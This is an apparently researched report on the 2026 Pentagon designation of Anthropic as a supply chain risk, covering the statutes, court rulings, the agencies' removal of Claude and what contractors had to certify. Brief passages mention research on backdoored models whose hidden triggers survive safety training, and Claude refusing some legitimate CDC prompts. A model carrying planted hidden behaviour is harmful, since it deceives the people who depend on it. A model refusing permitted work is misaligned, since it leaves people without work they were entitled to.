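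The formal paperwork came afterwards. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo setting out the risk. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters the next day, one under each statute, according to a law firm's account, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in its opening appeal brief that it did not receive the Section 4713 determination itself until 19 March.

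The fifth document was a memo in which the department's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The California court dates the memo 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. The deadline is therefore 1 or 2 September, depending on which date is right.

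Both statutes are much narrower than Hegseth's post. Section 3252 covers national security systems, including those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons. Its implementing rules exclude equipment a contractor buys only incidentally to a contract. Section 4713 applies to information technology more generally, but an agency head can use it only for that agency's own purchasing.

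The two statutes would apply differently to Tern Software, the imaginary subcontractor whose aircraft repair scheduler calls Claude. Section 3252 would probably not apply, because a repair scheduler is unlikely to count as a national security system. Section 4713 probably would, because the scheduler puts Claude into a product the Navy uses. Neither statute would cover the version Tern sells to airlines. If Hegseth's post reached subcontractors, it would have barred Tern from paying Anthropic for anything.

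The government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on "any commercial activity". Its lawyers argued that the court should not take that sentence of Hegseth's post literally, since he had no power to issue such an order. Judge Rita Lin of the California court rejected this argument, pointing out that the department could enforce the post quietly by not giving new contracts to firms that ignored it. The government had also refused in March to agree to a court order blocking the sentence. Contractors therefore had good reason to be cautious, even though the government would not defend the order.

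### What was forbidden, date by date

The table gives the position once each step took effect. An "unrelated firm" is one with no government work.

| Step | A defence contractor could not | A civilian agency could not | An unrelated firm could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February: the two posts | Do any business with Anthropic | Use Anthropic's technology | No restriction |
| 4 March: designation letters | Do any business with Anthropic, or supply Claude for Defense Department systems | Use Anthropic's technology | No restriction |
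| 26 March: injunction in California | Use Claude in Defense Department work that Section 4713 covers | No restriction | No restriction |
| 8 April: appeals court refuses a stay | Same as 26 March | No restriction | No restriction |
| 27 August: final ruling in California | Same as 26 March | No restriction | No restriction |
| 25 September: appeals court ruling | Same as 26 March | No restriction | No restriction |

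On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. It stopped Hegseth and the agencies Anthropic had sued from carrying out either post or the Section 3252 designation. The order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause.

Only the D.C. Circuit can review the Section 4713 designation, so Lin could not rule on it. Anthropic asked that court for a stay to suspend the designation during the case, but three judges refused on 8 April. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

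The rules for contractors stopped changing in late March. Anthropic lost on 8 April, won on 27 August and lost again on 25 September, but these decisions affected how long the remaining ban was likely to last, not what contractors had to do. Claude was still not allowed in defence work after the August decision, though someone following the headlines could easily have concluded that it was.

Civilian agencies could use Claude again after the injunction, but several had already removed it and nobody could make them restore it.

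### "An adversary" and "any person"

Both statutes use the term "supply chain risk" but define it in different words. Congress wrote the Section 3252 definition in 2010 and the Section 4713 definition in 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
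| To what | A national security system | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

If a commander wants to use Claude for a lawful surveillance programme and Anthropic's contract forbids it, an official relying on Section 3252 has to show that Anthropic is an adversary who might subvert the system. Under Section 4713, which covers "any person", the official has to show that Anthropic might "manipulate" how the product works to "deny" its use. The Section 4713 case is easier to argue, at least if "manipulate" can cover openly enforcing a contract.

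Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's terms gave it "an operational veto" and that this met the Section 3252 definition. Lin read the definition as describing covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. If it did, she reasoned, the limits Congress put on the Secretary would mean nothing.

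The D.C. Circuit had easier wording to interpret in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Section 4713 requires no bad motive. According to CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a supplier that limits what its product may be used for does both. The majority concluded that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

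Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history in Congress, as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also argued that if enforcing a restriction counts as manipulation, as it does under the majority's reading, then a contractor with a restriction that the department thinks unreasonable is certain to count as a manipulator, because it has said in advance that it will enforce the restriction.

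The 2018 wording gives the majority some support. Congress already had the older definition and replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", which looks like a deliberate widening. But "any person" settles only who can pose the risk, not what that person has to do, and the first two items on the list, sabotage and malicious code, both involve hostility. The dictionary meanings are also so broad that the definition would exclude almost nobody, since every software company skilfully arranges the design of its product and every licence declines to allow something.

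The majority can fairly reply that the definition is not the only limit, because an official must also find that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But these limits are weak if judges leave the findings to the official. The majority stressed that the department was due "more deference" on questions involving national security. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk, and it allowed the department to cut ties with Anthropic completely. The department did not have to settle for alternatives such as keeping Claude out of the most sensitive work or testing it more often.

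Kevin Frazier, a lawyer writing for the national security law site Lawfare, sided with the dissent. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), he criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. That is a good objection, but courts that find a text clear usually give less weight to what legislators said about it.

### Why motive mattered in one court

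Lin's August ruling rests on constitutional grounds as well as the definition. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond.

Her evidence of retaliation was mostly the government's own words. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had vetted Anthropic for classified work, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

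Officials also behaved as if they did not believe the finding. In February Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was beginning to use it.

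The procedure was also poor. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. The law also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed such measures.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract provided. Accepting the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed that risk, so the refusal could not explain the designation. Her reasoning is sound but a little too simple, because officials could honestly think that a company willing to refuse them on principle was also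 more likely to tamper with a model. But they had no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do so.

Much of this evidence carries less weight under the majority's reading of Section 4713. Michael's email undercuts the designation if the danger was sabotage, because an agency would not hurry to sign a contract with a company it expected to sabotage its systems. If the danger was the two restrictions themselves, a deal removing them would have ended it, and negotiating with the company the day after designating it would be consistent. The choice of definition therefore affected the weight of the evidence as well as which law applied.

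The two rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes, but they also disagree about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit on his authority in a designation he signed on the same day over the same dispute.

The two courts also differed over notice. Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days before hers, which held that the Defense Department should have given Hesai notice and a chance to answer before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and thirty days to respond, but an official can act first in an urgent case. Hegseth did so, and the D.C. Circuit majority upheld it. The department later reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. According to *Anthropic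 Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), Anthropic then filed a second, "protective" petition so that a victory over the March decision would not leave the June one in place. The court joined the two cases and rejected both.

Anthropic lost on some of its claims in California. Lin rejected its claim that the President had no authority to tell agencies to stop using a product, because the company had not shown which limit on his power he had broken. One of its claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, also failed because she found that they had taken only interim steps.

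### A supplier that can refuse

The government has a serious argument about continuity, which its bad procedure makes easy to overlook. A military that builds a supplier's product into its operations needs to know that the product will keep working in the same way when it is needed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, against fifteen for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objected to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its technology, because that leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on.

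If Claude is unavailable on the day of an operation, planners face the same gap whether Anthropic acted from malice, conscience or a misread contract. An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal faults in the designation, but also found that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

The government offered some evidence. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions, which would be alarming in wartime. Also in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which was not adapted to its work. Nobody alleged bad intent, and Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, but a supplier's safety settings had interrupted legitimate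 government work.

Michael's memo went further, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared "drift", meaning that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered this in detail, and the government did not contest the answer. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which a cloud company or a defence contractor runs. Once the model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. An improved version is a separate model, which the department and cloud companies test before approving. Anthropic cannot see what staff type, and it cannot enforce its two restrictions technically because they exist only in the contract.

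Within weeks of the designation, the government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. By 24 March he was writing only about updates. In the summer the government's lawyers said the danger was a "poisoned" new version, and told Lin that access to running models was not the department's true concern. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 July they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that hidden problems are a real danger.

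This later argument is better than the first. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, safety training did not remove a trigger that researchers had hidden in a model, which supports the view that testing can miss planted behaviour. Two of the appeals judges raised similar worries at the hearing on 19 May. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas remarked that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

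All large AI models are opaque. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of the company as a justification. If hidden behaviour is the danger, the department should worry just as much about the models that replaced Claude. It could test all of them harder, control when it installs new versions and keep an alternative ready. Removing one supplier deals with that supplier's conduct but not with the risk of hidden behaviour in other models.

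A sudden cut-off is a more realistic risk for contractors than for the department. Anthropic's answer concerned models running on the department's own systems, but a firm like Tern would normally use the ordinary hosted service, where Anthropic can close an account, retire a model or, through automatic safeguards, intervene in requests it considers harmful. If Tern's scheduler stopped summarising mechanics' notes for one of those reasons, the Navy would have a small continuity problem that testing at the Pentagon would not have prevented.

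The department also had a practical reason for wanting more than the right to stop buying Claude. It can easily cancel its own contracts, but Claude could still reach it inside a subcontractor's product. Lin answered that the memo had not mentioned this, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which may well include a Claude subscription. A contract clause barring Claude from particular systems would close that gap without labelling Anthropic an adversary.

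### Since the September ruling

In its petition for rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

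The court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a split panel and a contrary ruling from another federal court make one more likely here.

A decision to rehear the case would not by itself lift the designation, which the judges refused to suspend in April. It would stay in force until a court suspended it or struck it down, so contractors still have to plan around it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

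On 2 April the government appealed the March injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin's final ruling in August has since replaced that injunction, so the government would probably have to appeal the new ruling to change the outcome. If it won, the Section 3252 designation could return. The ban on "any commercial activity" would be much harder to revive, because the government has conceded that no statute supports it.

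If the D.C. Circuit refuses a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Congress could settle the argument over motive by adding a few words to the 2018 definition. The quickest way out is for the department that made the designation to withdraw it. Michael thought the two sides were "very close" to a contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

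## How US agencies and the Pentagon stopped using Claude

Civilian agencies began shutting off Claude within hours of President Trump's post on 27 February 2026, though they had no dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department, whose contract dispute had caused the ban, kept using Claude for about seven more months, including in military operations in Iran. It could not have stopped as quickly because it had almost nothing ready to replace Claude on its classified networks.

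### The first week in civilian agencies

Most of what is public about that week comes from the agencies' alerts and emails, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in August. The last column of the table shows whether Judge Rita Lin considered each step final or interim, a distinction that decided one of Anthropic's claims.

| Agency | Date | What it did | Final? |
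|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | 27 February | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a service that supplies AI to other agencies | Yes |
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | Blocked its staff's access | Yes |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 27 February | Announced that it would disable staff accounts | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to approve a Claude model | Yes |
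| State | Within days | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | Yes |
| Treasury | 2 March | Ended all use, with the models gone by the end of the week | Yes |
| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until it received further guidance | No |
| Homeland Security | Early March | Ordered firewalls to block Anthropic's tools | Yes |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Early March | Paused work that used Anthropic's AI | Yes |

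GSA's decision affected more people outside its own offices than any other agency's did. Agencies that used Claude only through USAi lost access even if their own managers hadn't decided to stop using it. GSA also dropped Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that other agencies buy from, so those agencies lost an easy way to replace that access.

The nuclear security agency, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, went further than the others by telling its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI. It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Nuclear project teams using Claude had to stop their projects at least until they had removed it, whereas a Treasury engineer who lost Claude could switch to a rival coding assistant the same afternoon.

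Hardly any of these agencies seem to have checked what depended on Claude before they removed it. In Lin's account, only HHS raised the question. It announced the shut-off on a Friday and told employees the following Monday, 2 March, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The 2017 Kaspersky directive had put the checks before the removal.

Agencies moved quickly because Trump had told all of them to stop immediately, and civilian agencies had to guess whether his six-month phase-out included them. An official who moved too slowly risked a public reprimand from the White House, while one who moved too fast disrupted some colleagues' work for about a week. A Pentagon official told Reuters in March that staff were complying with an order they thought wasteful because "no one wants to end their career over this". The chief information officer of another federal agency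 took the opposite approach. That agency planned to drag out its phase-out in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ended.

Lin's distinction between final and interim steps is a poor guide to how much the shut-offs disrupted work. HHS's shut-off counts as interim, although staff had only a few hours to save their projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal counts as final, although nobody there had started using the model.

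### Access returns in April

In March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required the sued agencies to stop applying Trump's post and "any and all other agency actions taken in response" to it, including their shut-offs of Claude.

The government told Lin on 6 April that it had withdrawn its guidance against Anthropic and restored access across its systems, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). The same day, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that staff were getting notices that they could again use Claude for Government, which Veterans Affairs had suspended.

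GSA gave the clearest public account of what it restored. It withdrew the February announcement, returned Anthropic to its earlier position, and promised to offer Anthropic's models in its own chatbot, GSA Chat (GSA, 2026). It is harder to tell which other agencies resumed using Claude, because an agency could comply with the injunction by lifting its block and still leave its staff on whatever they had switched to.

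Staff had been without Claude for about five weeks. HHS had urged its employees to use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. Staff at State and the Treasury had also kept working with other companies' models. Many had little reason to switch back, because the government had already appealed and a manager who rebuilt a team's work around Claude in April could have lost access again in May.

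The five weeks were much like Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT, except that federal staff had strong alternatives from the first day. Those hurt most were probably people with half-finished projects in Claude and the nuclear teams that had to stop work. There are no public figures on how many people were in either group.

### Why Claude was hard to take off classified networks

The Defense Department runs its classified work on networks closed to the public internet. Staff there can't use an ordinary hosted model, so a cloud company or a contractor has to install a copy inside the network. Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the security hurdles for this in late 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

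When the phase-out began, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Elon Musk's company xAI had recently signed an agreement to put its Grok model on classified systems, but people familiar with the matter doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude.

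Claude had also become part of other software, above all the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that military staff use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to weapons. It turned large amounts of raw information into readable summaries. Maven could therefore run without Claude, but its users had built many prompts and automated workflows with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software around a new model. One defence official admitted that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

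People close to the work gave very different estimates of how long this would take. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. All three may have been right, because they were describing different parts of the job.

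The slow part is security approval, which has several layers.

- The supplier needs a security clearance, which took Anthropic eighteen months.
- The cloud service that carries the model needs a certificate for the kind of data it will hold. Claude got the highest ones for unclassified work in June 2025.
- The cloud company and the department test each new model before they approve it for use.
- A system that already has approval may need it again when somebody replaces the model inside it, which is the step Saunders had in mind.

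Google and OpenAI could skip some of this because their models already ran on military systems. But no supplier could skip the last layer, which applies to the system rather than the supplier, so a department with several willing vendors still needed months.

### March to October

The department's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell on 1 or 2 September. Amodei had offered more than once during the negotiations to help the department move to another supplier.

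The department began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, three days after Hegseth designated Anthropic. It wanted to learn which 25 "power users" preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from 21 May. The tests were still running on that date, when nearly half of the 180 days had passed.

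In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). Different parts of the military left Claude at different times, so a single date for the whole department can mislead.

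A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building new workflows with Claude, and others were preparing to switch back once the dispute ended. They could reasonably expect a deal because the two sides had been close to one in early March, although Michael had since declared the talks dead. But they would later have to rebuild any workflow they built on Claude after February.

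On 31 August, a day or two before the deadline, the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal had offered only Gemini until then. The department was still negotiating to add Claude when the dispute began, so the portal's users did not lose any model they already had.

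On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes no explanation of what he was counting. The figure could refer to systems, users or daily queries, each of which would mean a different amount of progress, and the remaining 10% could be a few forgotten programs or the hardest cases.

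The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products about five weeks late. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, the department was late because Claude was in so many systems.

Seven months is still much shorter than the 12 to 18 estimated by Saunders, who had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. He was describing the ordinary process, whereas the department was acting on its Secretary's order during a war. It may have moved approvals to the front of the queue, which would show that much of the usual delay is waiting time. It may also have cut some checks short. The department has not published enough to tell whether it did either, and shortened checks would matter a good deal for systems that help choose targets.

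### Conflicting accounts of the result

The people in charge of the change call it a success. Others who worked with the tools, most of whom spoke anonymously, were less happy.

| Question | Officials and Palantir | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| When did Maven stop using Claude? | "Months ago" (Michael, 10 September) | Claude was still in Maven days before the October announcement (BBC's sources) |
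| Are the new models better? | Maven users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and Grok is much faster (Michael, September) | Claude "is the best", and Grok often gives inconsistent answers (an IT contractor, March) |
| Did work suffer? | No operational impact (Palantir's technology chief, October) | Some staff were searching large datasets by hand in Excel (a Pentagon official, March) |

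The accounts of Maven are the hardest to reconcile. Michael may have meant that most users had moved, with Claude still installed for the rest or as a fallback. He may also have been too optimistic, since he had led the department's side of the dispute and promised a quick exit. The BBC's sources had less reason to misstate the date, although people who liked Claude might have enjoyed embarrassing him. Their version also fits the missed deadline better, because if Maven, the best-known obstacle, had moved by early summer, it is odd that the rest took until October.

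The disagreement about quality is partly due to timing. The contractor was comparing the models available in March, and Michael was comparing those available in September, after the three replacement companies had had six months to improve theirs, so both could be right. Michael's claim about users' preferences is also weaker than it sounds, because he was reporting what users had told the department that had just taken Claude away from them.

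Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" without any operational effect. The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar knows Maven well, but he also has a commercial interest in describing the switch as easy. Palantir sells Maven, and he said in the same interview that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving the company's commercial growth.

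Sankar also said that planning a thousand strikes in a day once took fifty people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. If that is even roughly true, a few days without a working model would have been very damaging during a war, so his claim of "no operational impact" is believable only if the replacement was running before Claude was removed. The evidence suggests that it was, since the department was still using Claude in Iran weeks after blacklisting the company and kept it until other models were approved. HHS and the Treasury removed Claude before putting a replacement in place, which was safe for them only because their staff already had other chatbots and coding tools.

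Even so, an operation can go to plan while the staff behind it work longer hours. Neither the Excel searches nor the time developers spent rebuilding their data-sifting agents would have shown up as an operational failure.

Nobody outside the department appears to have measured any of this. Classified work leaves no public records like those that let economists study Italy's block. The test with 25 power users comes closest, but it recorded only which model they liked. That helps in judging what people will agree to use, but it doesn't show whether their reports got better or worse.

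Staff may even prefer the worse model at first. Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that it would increase in the early months. Staff had learned by trial and error where Claude went wrong, and they would go on checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones. The new model could easily seem better only because nobody had found its faults yet. The department could find out which is better by giving analysts the same tasks with the old and new models and having others mark the results without knowing which model was used. If it has done so, it has not published the results.

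An official who used GenAI.mil told Vincent that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression and probably overstates the difference. The official blamed the portal more than its models, because the portal did not let staff build agents, connect other software to it or use it inside their email. Adding Claude to the portal without changing anything else would not have closed most of the gap.

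### Michael's admission

On 10 September Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. He said the leading model changes every month or so, and a military tied to one supplier could be left with one that had fallen behind.

He was right about the mistake. His admission also supports what an official conceded in February, that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. The department had other vendors, but their models were not yet in use for classified work.

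Michael's reasoning, though, supports adding suppliers more than removing one. If nobody can predict who will lead next month, a department that permanently bars one of the strongest developers will sometimes have to do without the best model. Michael would answer that Anthropic's conditions made its models unreliable, however good they were. This is a serious objection if he means the two contract restrictions. But under a contract with several suppliers, the department could have used Claude for everything except the two forbidden purposes and given that work to another supplier.

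Using several models also takes more work, because each one has to pass its own security tests and staff have to learn its faults. The department spent much of 2026 doing this work in a hurry. It could have done it in 2025, when it had no deadline and could still compare the new models with Claude.

### Mythos

While the Defense Department was removing Claude, other officials wanted a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April, twelve days after the injunction, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model for finding and fixing security weaknesses before attackers use them. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. It helped its national security customers secure critical software at no charge.

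Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. News reports from around the same time, cited by Lin, said the White House's Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules that would let agencies use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency were already starting to deploy it.

NASA's use was lawful because the injunction had lifted the ban on civilian agencies. The National Security Agency's use is much harder to explain, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, where the Section 4713 designation was still in force. The agency may have been trying Mythos on isolated machines or may have had special permission. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it wanted to collaborate with a company it called an unacceptable risk.

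The simplest explanation is that officials could replace a chatbot that summarises documents but had no substitute for Mythos that spring. Security agencies also had reason to study Mythos whatever they thought of Anthropic, since a model that finds weaknesses for defenders could also find them for attackers. That would justify testing it on an isolated computer. Everyday use would be harder to reconcile with the designation, because a hidden fault in a security tool can do more harm than one in a summariser.

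It is unclear whether the National Security Agency was still using Mythos in October. By then the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using all of Anthropic's products, which would include Mythos if the agency followed the same order as the rest of the department.

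## What the Anthropic orders did to contractors and small firms

The Defense Department set its own deadline to stop using Claude and let it slip by five weeks. Its contractors officially had the same 180 days, but many learned what they had to do only near the end, from several offices that gave different instructions.

### Down the chain

The department started with its largest suppliers. On 25 February, two days before President Trump's post, it asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Boeing's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic, though it could still have been using Claude through other suppliers.

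After the designation, the department's chief information officer told contracting officers to notify firms within 30 days. Firms had to confirm full compliance in writing within 180 days. These details come from the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April. The chief information officer's memo also ruled out ordinary waivers. Only that officer could grant a temporary exemption, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". A part of the department had to apply and show that it had no workable alternative. Tern Software, the imaginary thirty-person subcontractor, would have had to persuade the aerospace firm it works for to persuade a Navy office to apply.

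The associations told the court that their members had to start within days or weeks, because officials could demand written confirmation under each contract. Other firms heard much later. In mid-July, the law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) described enforcement as just beginning, with requests arriving quickly from several directions. That left about seven weeks before the deadline. Both accounts can be true if the department approached big technology suppliers in spring and most other contractors in summer, but the later group got far less notice than the memo had promised.

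The chain is weakest at its last step, where subcontractors have to question their own software suppliers. The company that makes Tern's help-desk software may have no government contract and no duty to answer a questionnaire. If it ignores Tern's email, Tern has to replace the software or sign without knowing what the software contains.

### What firms had to sign

Agencies, and even offices within one agency, sent out different forms with different deadlines. On the simplest forms Mayer Brown saw, a firm ticked a box stating that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in a particular contract. Some were so badly drafted that a firm could arguably have ticked either box.

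Prime contractors often sent their subcontractors something longer. Their questionnaires asked:

- whether the firm used Anthropic's products or models itself
- whether anything it delivered ran on them
- whether its own subcontractors or vendors used them in its product
- whether it planned to adopt them in future
- whether it could remove them completely, and how soon.

Some prime contractors also wrote their own certificates. A subcontractor could either certify, after a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its vendors, that Anthropic's products were absent, or admit using them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date.

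Those certificates demanded more than the law did. The standard clause that carries Section 4713 into contracts, 52.204-30, requires a reasonable inquiry. A firm that finds a banned product has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a note from the law firm A&O Shearman. Under the Huawei rules, a reasonable inquiry does not require an audit. It is sensible for a prime contractor to protect itself by asking for one, but the subcontractor then has to promise something that the government never asked for and that it probably cannot do, since it has no right to inspect its vendors' systems.

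Some firms received requests even though their contracts did not contain the relevant clause. Mayer Brown advised contractors to find the clause before answering, to say exactly which contracts and systems they had checked, and to explain any use of Claude outside defence work that they meant to continue. This is good advice for a firm that has a lawyer and a customer willing to accept an edited form. Tern can propose its own wording, but the aerospace firm's purchasing office may want the original form completed by Friday.

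### Code that Claude had already written

The hardest question on these forms concerned work that Claude had already helped to produce. The trade associations told the appeals court that their members use Claude to write code at every level of their products, that nobody can cleanly remove this code, and that firms often cannot tell which lines came from Claude. The associations wanted the court to see the ban as costly, but they are right about this. Some firms have a partial record because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by default adds a line crediting Claude to the updates it makes. Code that a programmer copied from a chat window has no such credit, and colleagues may have rewritten it many times since.

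Government lawyers agreed in court that a Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a national security system. Wiley Connect pointed out that the department could still forbid this, but not under that designation.

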